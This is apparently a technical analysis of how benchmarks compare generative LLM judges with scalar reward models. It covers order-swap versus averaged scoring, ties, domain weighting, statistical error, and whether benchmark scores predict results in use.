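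These different chance levels make some of JudgeBench's scores easy to misread. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, about twice what a judge would get by guessing afresh each time, though Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing. They also note that most of the trained judges scored well below 50%. One of them, Prometheus 2 (7B), scored 34.9% but gave conflicting verdicts on 52.3% of pairs, so it was right on about 73% of the rest.

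On the coding pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26.2% as a judge, while four of the five scalar models scored exactly 50%. Each score is about what that type of evaluator would get by guessing, so the 24-point gap doesn't show that the scalar models are better at judging code. The scoring rule may also explain part of the earlier finding that language models solve coding problems better than they judge them, since the models had to solve each problem only once.

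An example shows how the rule separates equally capable evaluators. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content in 30% of pairs. In the other 70%, the order makes no difference and the judge is right 80% of the time. Its two possible scores are

$$\text{order-swap: } 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56, \qquad \text{averaging: } 0.56 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71.$$

A scalar model might be unable to distinguish the responses in the same 30% of pairs and be right in 80% of the rest. In the pairs it can't distinguish, it still gives one response a slightly higher number, and half the time that response is the correct one. The model therefore scores 71% under both rules, which is 15 points above the judge under the order-swap rule and equal to the judge under averaging.

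### JudgeBench scores with the two orders averaged

If a judge never gives a tie or an invalid answer, every contradictory pair contains exactly one correct verdict. Averaging then adds half the inconsistency rate $i$ to its score:

$$\text{averaged score} = \text{order-swap score} + \frac{i}{2}.$$

Tan and colleagues published enough data to apply this formula to two trained judges, the Skywork critics, which gave no ties or invalid answers in 700 trials.

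| | Inconsistent pairs | Order-swap score | Averaged score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork critic, 8B (judge) | 18.9% | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| Skywork critic, 70B (judge) | 18.3% | 57.4 | 66.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 0 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

The 8B critic and the 8B scalar model come from the same developer and are both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The scalar model leads by 8.9 points under the order-swap rule and trails by 0.6 under averaging, a difference too small to separate the models with 350 pairs. Changing the scoring rule alone shifts the gap by 9.4 points.

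GPT-4o, with the Arena-Hard prompt, scored 56.6%, which is 7.7 points below Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best scalar model. If GPT-4o gave no ties and inconsistent verdicts on 15.4% of pairs, it would match that model under averaging. Tan and colleagues report inconsistency rates only for the trained judges, but both Skywork critics have rates above 15.4%, so the scoring rule could easily account for the whole deficit. The penalty for judging its own responses, estimated earlier at about 8 points, could also account for it. The two corrections overlap and shouldn't be added, because a judge that is uncertain about its own responses is also more likely to give inconsistent verdicts on them.

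The result for o3-mini doesn't depend on the rule. At high reasoning effort it scored 80.9%, 16.6 points above the same scalar model. If it gave no ties, averaging could only increase that lead, up to 26 points if every failure was a contradiction. These models are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. A win under the order-swap rule is strong evidence in a judge's favour, though a narrow loss may be due to the rule. A win is weaker evidence if the judge often gives one correct verdict and one tie, because the order-swap rule gives full credit for that combination.

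### Whether a contradiction should count as an error

Tan and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that a judge whose verdicts conflict is either guessing or unable to tell the responses apart reliably. This is a fair description of the judge, but it also fits a scalar model that prefers one response by 0.01, and the rule does not detect that model's uncertainty.

A better defence is that order bias can do harm that ordinary guessing doesn't. Suppose a developer uses the judge from the example to compare a new chatbot with an old one, and always puts the new one's response first. If the two chatbots are equally good, the new one wins 65% of the comparisons: the 30% that depend on position and half of the remaining 70%. A scalar model's guesses would favour neither chatbot on average. The developer could fix this by randomising the order, but wouldn't learn that this was necessary from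 a benchmark that only averages the two orders.

Feng and colleagues provide evidence that inconsistent judges also tend to be less accurate. They tested 13 language models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each, and measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when the answers swapped places. A win in one order and a tie in the other counted as a change, which is stricter than JudgeBench's rule. Across the 13 judges, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions that had RewardBench 2 labels.

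The next table gives the rate for easy comparisons, where the answers come from six models of very different ability, and for hard ones, where all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

(In their abstract, Feng and colleagues say that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their detailed results support this only for Gemini.)

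The human figures come from 20 graduate students, who judged the answers to a sample of 50 questions. Different people saw the two orders, so the rate includes ordinary disagreement between annotators as well as any effect of order. Still, such a panel would score no points on a third of the hard pairs under an equally strict rule. The jump in the rate from easy to hard pairs also suggests that the order-swap rule lowers judges' scores most on benchmarks where one model writes both responses, as in JudgeBench.

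The right rule depends on what happens to contradictory verdicts. A system that has to pick a response can toss a coin when the verdicts conflict, which gives it the averaged score on average. It may do better by comparing the judge's confidence in the two orders. The order-swap score is too low for this use, because a second call can only lower it. A developer filtering training data can instead discard the contradictory pairs. With the judge in the example, this would keep 70% of the pairs, and the judge would be right on 80% of those. The developer could do the same with a scalar model by discarding pairs with small margins, so a fair test would discard the same share of pairs for both evaluators.

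### Which rule later papers use

Later papers may score JudgeBench by either rule. Wu and colleagues report 72.43% for the always-reasoning 8-billion-parameter version of their fast-slow judge. That is 507 out of 700, and no whole number of pairs out of 350 gives the same percentage (253 gives 72.29% and 254 gives 72.57%). Their breakdown of fast and slow verdicts also covers 700 JudgeBench cases, so they seem to have scored the two orders separately, which amounts to averaging.

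At least some of the other judges in their comparison have order-swap scores. They list GPT-4o at 59.8%, which is Tan and colleagues' result with the four categories weighted equally instead of by number of pairs. They list J1-Llama-8B, a trained judge, at 42.0%. A score that low is common under the order-swap rule, but under averaging it would mean the judge tended to pick the wrong answer.

The difference matters for the comparison with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model that leads the fast-slow judge by 73.4 to 72.4 on JudgeBench. If the judge gave contradictory verdicts on 18% of pairs, as the Skywork critics did, its order-swap score would be about 63% and the scalar model would lead by about 10 points. One paper can't establish usual practice, but it shows that a single results table can mix the two rules.

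### Choosing one response or rating all four

Malik and colleagues tested each judge on RewardBench 2 in two ways. In one, the judge saw all four responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and the highest rating won. If the correct response tied for the top rating, the judge got one point divided by the number of tied responses, so a two-way tie earned half a point. Malik and colleagues published the higher of each judge's two scores.

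Asking for the best of four responses penalises judges less than the order-swap rule does, because it requires only one verdict. Both kinds of evaluator would score 25% by guessing. If the correct response is equally likely to be in any position, the judge from the earlier example would score $0.56 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 63.5\%$, the same as the matching scalar model. Order bias can still make the judge miss items that it would otherwise get right.

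Rating each response separately avoids order bias but introduces ties. Suppose a judge gives the correct response the highest rating outright on 60% of items, and ties it with one other response for the top rating on another 20%. The judge would score 60% if ties counted as wrong, 70% with fractional credit and 80% if ties counted as right. Fractional credit is the natural choice because it equals the average result of breaking ties at random.

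Even so, whole-number ratings give scalar models an advantage. When a judge rates two responses 8, it gets half a point, no matter how strongly it prefers one of them. A scalar model gets a full point if its preference is correct, however slight. If it were right in 65% of these close cases, and they made up 20% of the benchmark, it would gain 3 percentage points over the judge.

The same judge can also reach different verdicts under the two methods. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings agreed with its pairwise choices on 68.5% of easy comparisons and only 32.5% of hard ones. The figures for GPT-5-Chat were 77.7% and 41.5%. Tied ratings probably cause much of the disagreement on hard comparisons, where the answers are similar in quality.

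The published scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash seem to include partial credit for tied ratings. Each model has at least one domain score that no whole number of correct answers could produce, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 89.8% on Math. Rating responses therefore probably worked better for these models than choosing among them. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the Skywork scalar model on Math without seeing the responses side by side, and despite losing some points to ties.

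Publishing the better of two results favours judges, though chance alone adds little to their scores. A judge's average on RewardBench 2 has a standard error of about 1 point, so if the two methods were equally good, taking the higher score would add roughly half a point. A real difference between prompts can have a much larger effect, as it did on Frick and colleagues' program-checked pairs.

Malik and colleagues report the better result to give judges their best chance, because there is no settled way to prompt them. Scalar models get a similar chance earlier, when developers choose which trained model to list or release. Malik and colleagues trained 120 of their own and list the best one for each combination of base model and training data, and other developers also choose which version to release. A fair comparison would include how many attempts each kind of evaluator had and whether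 the benchmark's own scores decided which attempt to report.

Safety filters on commercial services may also have lowered judges' scores. If every blocked prompt counted as a failure, filters would have to block about 40 of the 450 Safety prompts to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro trails the Skywork model on them. Closing that gap would reduce the Skywork model's overall lead from 4.6 points to 3.2.

When the judge rates each response separately, a filter could help it. In the Safety domain, the correct response declines the request and the other three comply, so a filter is more likely to block the incorrect ones. If a blocked response received the lowest rating, the judge would get the item right without assessing it. Builders can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the number of blocked calls and a second score that excludes the affected items.

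### The Ties domain

Some questions have several correct answers. One of the 102 prompts in RewardBench 2's Ties domain asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a good evaluator should rate red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues test for two conditions. The accuracy condition is that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The margin condition is that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the gap runs from the lowest correct score to the highest incorrect one, the second condition is

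$$\min_{\text{correct}} r - \max_{\text{incorrect}} r \;>\; \max_{\text{correct}} r - \min_{\text{correct}} r.$$

The table applies both conditions to invented scores from two scalar models and two judges.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (incorrect) | Gap | Spread | Accuracy | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar model A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass |
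| Scalar model B | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 | Pass | Fail |
| Judge A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Judge B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Pass | Pass |

Scalar model B ranks all the answers correctly, but the gap between its scores for red and violet is larger than the gap between violet and brown. In reinforcement learning, the model would do more to push a chatbot towards always answering "red" than to steer it away from "brown".

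A judge has to rate the answers to take this test, because naming a single best answer doesn't show the gap or the spread. Whole-number ratings leave little room for error. Judge A fails because it gave violet a 9 instead of a 10. If two correct answers differ by one point, every correct answer must be at least two points above every incorrect one. If a correct and an incorrect answer both get an 8, the judge fails the accuracy condition as well. This kind of tie becomes more likely as the number of answers grows.

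But coarse ratings can also help. A judge that gives every correct answer a 10, as Judge B does, has no spread between correct answers, which a scalar model almost never achieves. This may be why judges don't do badly on Ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Skywork model, and the two LMUnit judges scored above 90, higher than any scalar model among the leaders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score in that group, at 67.2.

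The published score is a weighted combination of the two conditions, but Malik and colleagues don't state the weights in their paper. An evaluator that met the accuracy condition on 90% of prompts and the margin condition on 60% would score 75 with equal weights and 81 if accuracy counted for 70%. Separate results for the two conditions would show whether an evaluator ranked wrong answers above right ones or only rated the right ones unevenly.

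### Votes, reasoning length and cost

Benchmark builders also decide how much computation a judge may use. A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A judge that samples its reasoning at random can give several verdicts and take the majority.

Majority voting helps on pairs where the judge is right more than half the time and hurts on the rest. Suppose the judge has an 80% chance of being right on 70% of the pairs and a 40% chance on the others. With one verdict per pair, its expected accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 68\%$. With a majority of five independent verdicts, the two chances become 94% and 32%, and accuracy rises to about 75%. With a very large number of votes, accuracy falls back to 70%, because the majority is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. The best number of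 votes depends on the mix of pairs, so a builder who tried several and published the highest score would be fitting the judge to the benchmark.

Using several different judges brings smaller gains in consistency. When Feng and colleagues combined three strong models, 24.5% of preferences on hard comparisons were unstable, against 25.0% for the best of the three alone. Having a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair reduced instability by 16.1% in relative terms, at little extra cost.

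Debate between several copies of a model can make its judgments worse. Feng and colleagues tested one such system, ChatEval, and found that instability on hard comparisons rose from 38.6% to 65.1% with a small Qwen model but fell with a larger one. On JudgeBench, ChatEval with two GPT-4o agents scored 34.0%, while GPT-4o alone scored 50.9% with the simplest prompt.

Longer reasoning helps more clearly on JudgeBench, where o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. Its lead over the best scalar model therefore ranges from 6 to 17 points, depending on the effort level the tester chooses.

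Other judges on the same leaderboard had much tighter limits. The Arena-Hard prompt allowed 4,096 tokens of output, with up to 4,096 more if the judge hadn't reached a verdict, although two earlier OpenAI reasoning models may have exceeded this. The Skywork critics had 2,048 tokens and Auto-J had 1,024. JudgeLM, an older trained judge that gives its scores before any explanation, had 16. JudgeLM and PandaLM could also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of long responses to make them fit. A low score for one of these judges partly reflects how much it could read or write.

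Reasoning makes some verdicts worse. When the 8-billion-parameter fast-slow judge reasoned about the 700 JudgeBench cases, it corrected 180 of its quick verdicts but spoiled 127 that had been right, for a net gain of 53 cases, or 7.6 points. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.12 seconds for a quick verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one, so reasoning took about 230 times as long.

The main results tables for JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 list accuracy without the computation used for inference. Wu and colleagues report token savings and running times, but only for their own judge. Leaving out computation favours reasoning judges, because their scores reflect the extra accuracy but not the computation that produced it. The omission matters little to someone choosing an evaluator for a few hundred difficult comparisons. But in reinforcement learning, where the evaluator may have to score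 millions of responses, a developer could use the same computation to run a much larger scalar model. A comparison for that use should give both kinds of evaluator the same amount of computation, or at least list seconds and tokens per item beside each score.

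## Checking whether a published comparison is fair

Most readers first meet a comparison of judges and scalar reward models as a finished results table. They can check it in seven steps, the first three of which usually need only the paper and a calculator:

1. See which evaluators are in the table and which strong ones are missing.
2. Find a judge and a scalar model with the same base model, and compare their training data.
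3. Look at the scores by domain and recalculate the averages.
4. Rescore the outputs under another reasonable rule.
5. Repeat the comparison with another generator or labeller.
6. Work out the statistical error of the gap.
7. Look for evidence that the leading evaluator does better in use.

The fast-slow paper by Wu and colleagues is a good test case, because it compares several evaluators built on Qwen3-8B and publishes detailed results.

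### Missing competitors

A comparison can mislead even when its numbers are correct. *RightDiff* presents a generative judge that lists the differences between two responses, turns the important ones into criteria, and applies them before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 81.1 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, and the paper claims it surpasses all open-source reward models. But the main table includes only four scalar models (SteerLM-RM-70B, Eurus-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and ArmoRM), all from 2024 or earlier.

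The next table adds four evaluators from the results of Wu and colleagues.

| | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM, best scalar model in the *RightDiff* table | Scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | Judge | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 84.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Scalar | 93.4 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
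| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Judge | 91.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 88.2 |

RightDiff leads ArmoRM by 2 points but trails the Skywork model with the same base by 7. Even the Skywork model half its size does better. The paper cites the Skywork-V2 report as a source of training data but leaves out the models the report introduced.

The missing evaluators include strong judges as well as strong scalar models, so the claim fails for both kinds. RightDiff may still be a good training method, but its table can't show that judges have overtaken scalar models. A quick check is to compare the release dates of the newest judge and the newest scalar model in the table. If one is two years older, the difference in their scores partly reflects two years of progress.

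### The same base model with different training

Wu and colleagues include strong recent models of both kinds. Their own judge can give its verdict in the first token or after reasoning, so the two methods can also be compared within one network.

| Evaluator built on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-slow model, first-token verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
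| Fast-slow model, always reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Reasoning beats the first-token verdict by 4.4, 7.9 and 7.3 points on the three benchmarks. The first-token verdict comes from a network that reads both responses together, unlike a true scalar model, so these gaps do not measure the advantage of judges over scalar models.

The training also differs from that of a scalar model. Writing $p$ for the probability of a letter, the loss for the first-token verdict is

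$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(p(\text{correct letter}) - p(\text{wrong letter})\big).$$

A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so this loss never falls below about 0.31. A scalar model's scores have no such limit, which lets its loss approach zero on pairs that it finds easy. (A second term in the training keeps the network from spreading probability over tokens other than the two letters.)

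The benefit of reasoning also depends on how the network learned to reason. Wu and colleagues first trained it to give the right letter and then used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning. They also tried each stage by itself:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters only | First token | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
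| Reasoning only | After reasoning | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| Letters, then reasoning | After reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

When each model gets only one stage of training, reasoning adds nothing on RewardBench and 3.3 points on RM-Bench. More than half of its published advantage on those two benchmarks requires both stages. On JudgeBench, most of the advantage remains with one stage. The 4-billion-parameter version, however, scored 55.1 on JudgeBench with only the reasoning stage, 12 points below the version trained only on letters, because it often failed to reach a definite verdict.

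The true scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores higher than the reasoning judge on two of the three benchmarks, but it was trained on about a thousand times as much preference data, so these results can't separate the effect of the scalar design from that of the data. A fair test would be to train Qwen3-8B with a scalar head on the same 20,000 pairs as the judge, then retrain both models with more data. Wu and colleagues list no scalar model trained this way.

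Researchers who have matched the base model disagree about which kind of model does better. Wang and colleagues found a large advantage for the generative model at 3 billion parameters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion. Scalar models improved only marginally when scaled up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. To limit contamination, that paper used benchmarks released within a month before its base model. The two papers also differ in their data and tests, so they don't establish a size at which generative judges overtake scalar models. Their results still make it risky to apply a finding from 8-billion-parameter models to much larger ones.

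### Domain scores and averages

The effect of reasoning varies widely within a benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on JudgeBench, Wu and colleagues give these scores:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token verdict | 62.6 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 67.9 |
| Always reasoning | 61.9 | 77.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Difference | −0.7 | +19.0 | +3.7 | +13.1 |

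Nearly all of the 7-point overall gain comes from logic puzzles and code, which are also the two categories in which o3-mini gained most from extra effort. On knowledge questions, reasoning made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter version and lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's score by 5.6 points. The overall gain is therefore a poor guide for a reader whose prompts are mostly factual.

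Readers can also use domain scores to check the overall ones. RewardBench's usual overall score is the unweighted average of its four section scores. GPT-4o's section scores are 96.1, 76.1, 86.6 and 88.1, which average 86.7, matching its published score. The reasoning judge's are 94.4, 85.0, 89.5 and 94.8, which average 90.9, but its published score is 91.9. Weighting the sections by their number of pairs gives 91.9. Wu and colleagues therefore seem to have averaged their own model's results over pairs, while copying overall scores averaged over sections for the models they compared it with.

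The same thing seems to have happened on RM-Bench. The domain scores of the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B average 70.1, which matches its published overall score, but the reasoning judge's average 85.9, below its published 88.2. On JudgeBench, mixing the two kinds of average puts the paper's own model, the reasoning judge, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's 59.8 weights the four categories equally, whereas the reasoning judge's 72.4 is close to an average weighted by category size. With equal weights, the judge would score about 75.7.

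The next table repeats the comparison with equal weight for each domain. It assumes that Skywork-Reward-V2's scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench are domain averages, like those of the other scalar models whose domain scores Wu and colleagues list.

| Judge minus scalar model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, as published | −1.8 | +5.6 | −1.0 |
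| 8 billion parameters, equal weights | −2.8 | +3.3 | +2.3 or unknown |
| 4 billion parameters, as published | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, equal weights | −4.2 | −0.8 | +2.5 or unknown |

The judge's lead on RM-Bench shrinks from 5.6 points to 3.3 at 8 billion parameters and becomes a small deficit at 4 billion. The JudgeBench result depends on how the Skywork model's 73.4 was averaged, which Wu and colleagues don't state. The judge is ahead by about 2 points if the four categories had equal weight, but the scalar model is ahead by 1 point if every pair had equal weight.

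The error also affects comparisons between judges. Wu and colleagues report that their hybrid beats BR-RM-Qwen-8B by 92.0 to 91.0 on RewardBench. With plain section averages, both score 91.0.

The conclusion that reasoning helps this network still holds, because both modes' scores are averaged in the same way. With equal weights, the gains from reasoning are 4.0, 6.8 and 8.8 points. Neither weighting is wrong, and a team can choose weights to suit its own prompts, as with the share of mathematics on RewardBench 2, but every row has to use the same weights.

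### Rescoring

The next check is whether the result holds under another scoring rule. The fast-slow judge's JudgeBench score seems to be averaged over both response orders. Under the stricter order-swap rule, the judge could score well below the Skywork model.

Zhou and Li's RMGAP, in which evaluators match responses to prompts, shows how much a comparison can depend on the measure. It measures accuracy on pairs and also has a best-of-four score, which is how often the evaluator ranks the intended response first. Zhou and Li also word each prompt in three ways, and the consistency score is the share of cases in which all three wordings produce the same complete ranking.

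| | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each response | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each response | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The 49.3% is the highest best-of-four score among the 24 set-ups that Zhou and Li tested, and guessing would give 25%. The best scalar model and the best judge are level on both pairs and best-of-four, so switching between these formats doesn't favour either of them. This differs from RMB, where longer lists lowered the judges' scores more than the scalar models'. Both evaluators also score higher on best-of-four than their accuracy on pairs would suggest. If the three comparisons behind each best-of-four result were independent, 70% accuracy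 on pairs would produce only $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$. They do better because a response that beats one rival tends to beat the others.

The two differ by 42 points on the third measure, consistency. Zhou and Li describe this as a weakness of generative ranking, and it would be one for a developer who needs stable scores. But four responses have 24 possible orders, and the measure counts a swap of the third and fourth as a failure even if the winner never changes. Even an evaluator that ignored the prompt and always ranked the longest response first would score 100% for consistency, though it would score 25% for best-of-four. For someone who only needs the winner, it is more useful to measure how often the winner changes.

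The two judges score 12 to 18 points lower when they rate each response separately instead of ranking all four. The scoring rule may cause part of this drop. Zhou and Li give an evaluator credit for a pair only if the intended response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. Ties probably explain why Qwen2.5-7B got only 43.8% of pairs right when it rated responses separately, which is worse than guessing. Giving half a point for a tie would be fairer and take no new model calls.

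### Other responses and other labels

Changing the generator or labeller takes more work. For the two Qwen3-8B evaluators, changing the labeller matters more, because GPT-4o wrote the responses for JudgeBench and most of RM-Bench, and neither evaluator is built on GPT-4o.

A cheaper method is to label only the pairs on which the evaluators disagree. If both choose the same response, they are right or wrong together, and the pair adds nothing to the gap between them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, built a competition between ten reward models on this principle:

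1. They took 1,000 prompts from six public tests and had them rewritten to reduce contamination. Language models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote five responses to each.
2. Every reward model scored every response. The researchers rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1.
3. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, they selected the ten response pairs with the largest disagreement. For models A and B with rescaled scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, this is the size of
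$$\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big].$$
4. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each of the 450 selected pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

The ranking looks very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1 but came last here, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2 but came first here, with 91.6%. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate how well a reward model handles new material.

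That conclusion depends heavily on the labeller. All ten competitors are scalar models, while a generative judge, Claude, decides every dispute. If a competitor tends to make the same mistakes as Claude, it will win disputes in which it was wrong, and selecting disagreements magnifies the effect. In the earlier example, two evaluators are each right on 80% of pairs, but one shares errors with the labeller and the other's errors are independent of both. The evaluators disagree on 32% of pairs, and each is right in half of those. The labeller sides with the correlated evaluator in 90% of the disputes where that evaluator is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, so the correlated evaluator wins 75% of disputes overall. The measured gap between the two evaluators is 16 points over all pairs and 50 points on the disputed pairs.

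The percentages are also easy to misread. When two models disagree, only one can match the label, so the average over all competitors must be close to 50% (here it is 49.9%). A score of 24.9% covers only the most extreme disagreements, which may be unlike the rest, so it doesn't mean that the model is wrong three times out of four in general. The rescaling may also affect which pairs are selected. One extreme score shrinks all of a model's other margins, so the selected pairs would be mostly those on which its opponent's margin is largest.

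Luo and colleagues include the choice of labeller among the design choices they analyse. To compare judges with scalar models, that analysis would have to include people or programs as labellers, since another language model may share Claude's errors. People could check all 450 pairs in a few days. A competition that included judges would also need a different way to measure disagreement, because a judge that outputs only a letter has no margin. The simplest is to draw a random sample from all the pairs on which a judge and a scalar model choose different responses. The gap on that sample, multiplied by the share of pairs in dispute, gives an unbiased estimate of the overall gap, which the ten most extreme cases do not.

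### Statistical error

Some published gaps are too small to need any other explanation than chance. For an accuracy of 64% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{350}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points. For the difference between two such scores, it is about 3.6 points if the errors are independent. The 1-point lead of Skywork-Reward-V2 over the reasoning judge on JudgeBench is well within that.

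This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. When both evaluators answer the same ones, a paired test is better. It uses only the pairs that one evaluator gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first evaluator alone is right on $b$ pairs and the second alone on $c$, out of $n$ in total, the gap and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

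Suppose one evaluator leads another by 14 pairs out of 350, or 4 percentage points. If the leader alone is right on 72 pairs and the other alone is right on 58, the standard error is 3.3 points and the lead could easily be chance. If those counts are 22 and 8, the standard error is 1.6 points and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02). A reader can't tell these cases apart from a table of accuracies, because the accuracies are the same in both.

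Wu and colleagues publish the necessary counts for their judge's two modes. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 of the 700 verdicts and made 127 correct ones wrong, so its 7.6-point gain has a standard error of 2.5 points. Pairing barely changes that standard error, because both modes were wrong in 68 cases, close to the 69 expected if their errors were independent. On RM-Bench, both were wrong in 623 of 7,962 cases, more than three times as many as expected under independence, so pairing cuts the standard error from 0.58 points to 0.44.

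Even a standard error of 2.5 points is a little too low, because the 700 verdicts seem to cover 350 pairs in both orders. If the two orders always gave the same outcome, the standard error would be 3.5 points. The gain from reasoning would still be a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 7 points. RM-Bench has the same problem on a larger scale, since each of its prompts supplies several comparisons. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single verdicts when they estimate the error.

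A paired test between the reasoning judge and Skywork-Reward-V2 requires results for each item. The lack of a paired test hardly matters on RewardBench, because the scalar model leads by 2.8 points with equal weights for the four sections, and the unpaired standard error of that lead is about 0.8.

### Performance in use

Some papers defend a benchmark by showing that its scores predict useful results. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2, whose scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-N results across 113 reward models. The 16 responses to each prompt came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators but found that too many of the 16 responses were already correct, leaving the reward models little to choose between. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to cases where the choice of evaluator matters a lot, and it would probably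 be lower for a strong generator.

The link between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results is much weaker. In the 17 training runs, nine reward models had reasonable benchmark scores and shared both a model family and training prompts with the language model being trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the trained models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on standard tests, so the 19-point gap made no visible difference.

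Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and training results is 0.72, calculated from the published table. Without the three deliberately weak reward models, it is −0.72. The sign changes because several of the highest-scoring reward models were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among decent ones, a higher score did not predict better training results in these runs.

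The 17 reward models are all scalar, so the runs can't show how a judge would have performed. It is also unclear whether the effect of model family applies to judges. If a mismatch harms training because the reward model's scores are unreliable on unfamiliar text, a judge from another family might be unreliable too, or its reasoning might prevent the problem.

High correlations between benchmarks don't rule out a tilt either. Malik and colleagues publish scores for these same 17 models on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.96 (0.78 without the three weak models). But all 17 are scalar models, so the correlation can't show whether either benchmark favours scalar models or judges.

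Including judges wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two benchmarks give identical scores, except that the second adds $T$ points to every judge. If the first benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of $s$, a share $q$ of the evaluators are judges, and judges and scalar models are otherwise equally good on average, the correlation between the benchmarks is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + q(1-q)T^2}}.$$

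Scores on two benchmarks can have a correlation of 0.93 even when the average gap between generative judges and scalar models differs by 8 points from one benchmark to the other, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points and equal numbers of each kind. A better check is to run the same judges and scalar models on both benchmarks and measure how much that gap changes.

How well an evaluator works in practice can also depend on how the developer uses it. Wang and colleagues found that their generative model helped only a little in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to a mismatch between training and use. The model learned to choose the better of two responses, but the reinforcement learning algorithm used the probability of its verdict as a score. If they are right, judges should do better when the developer uses only their choices.

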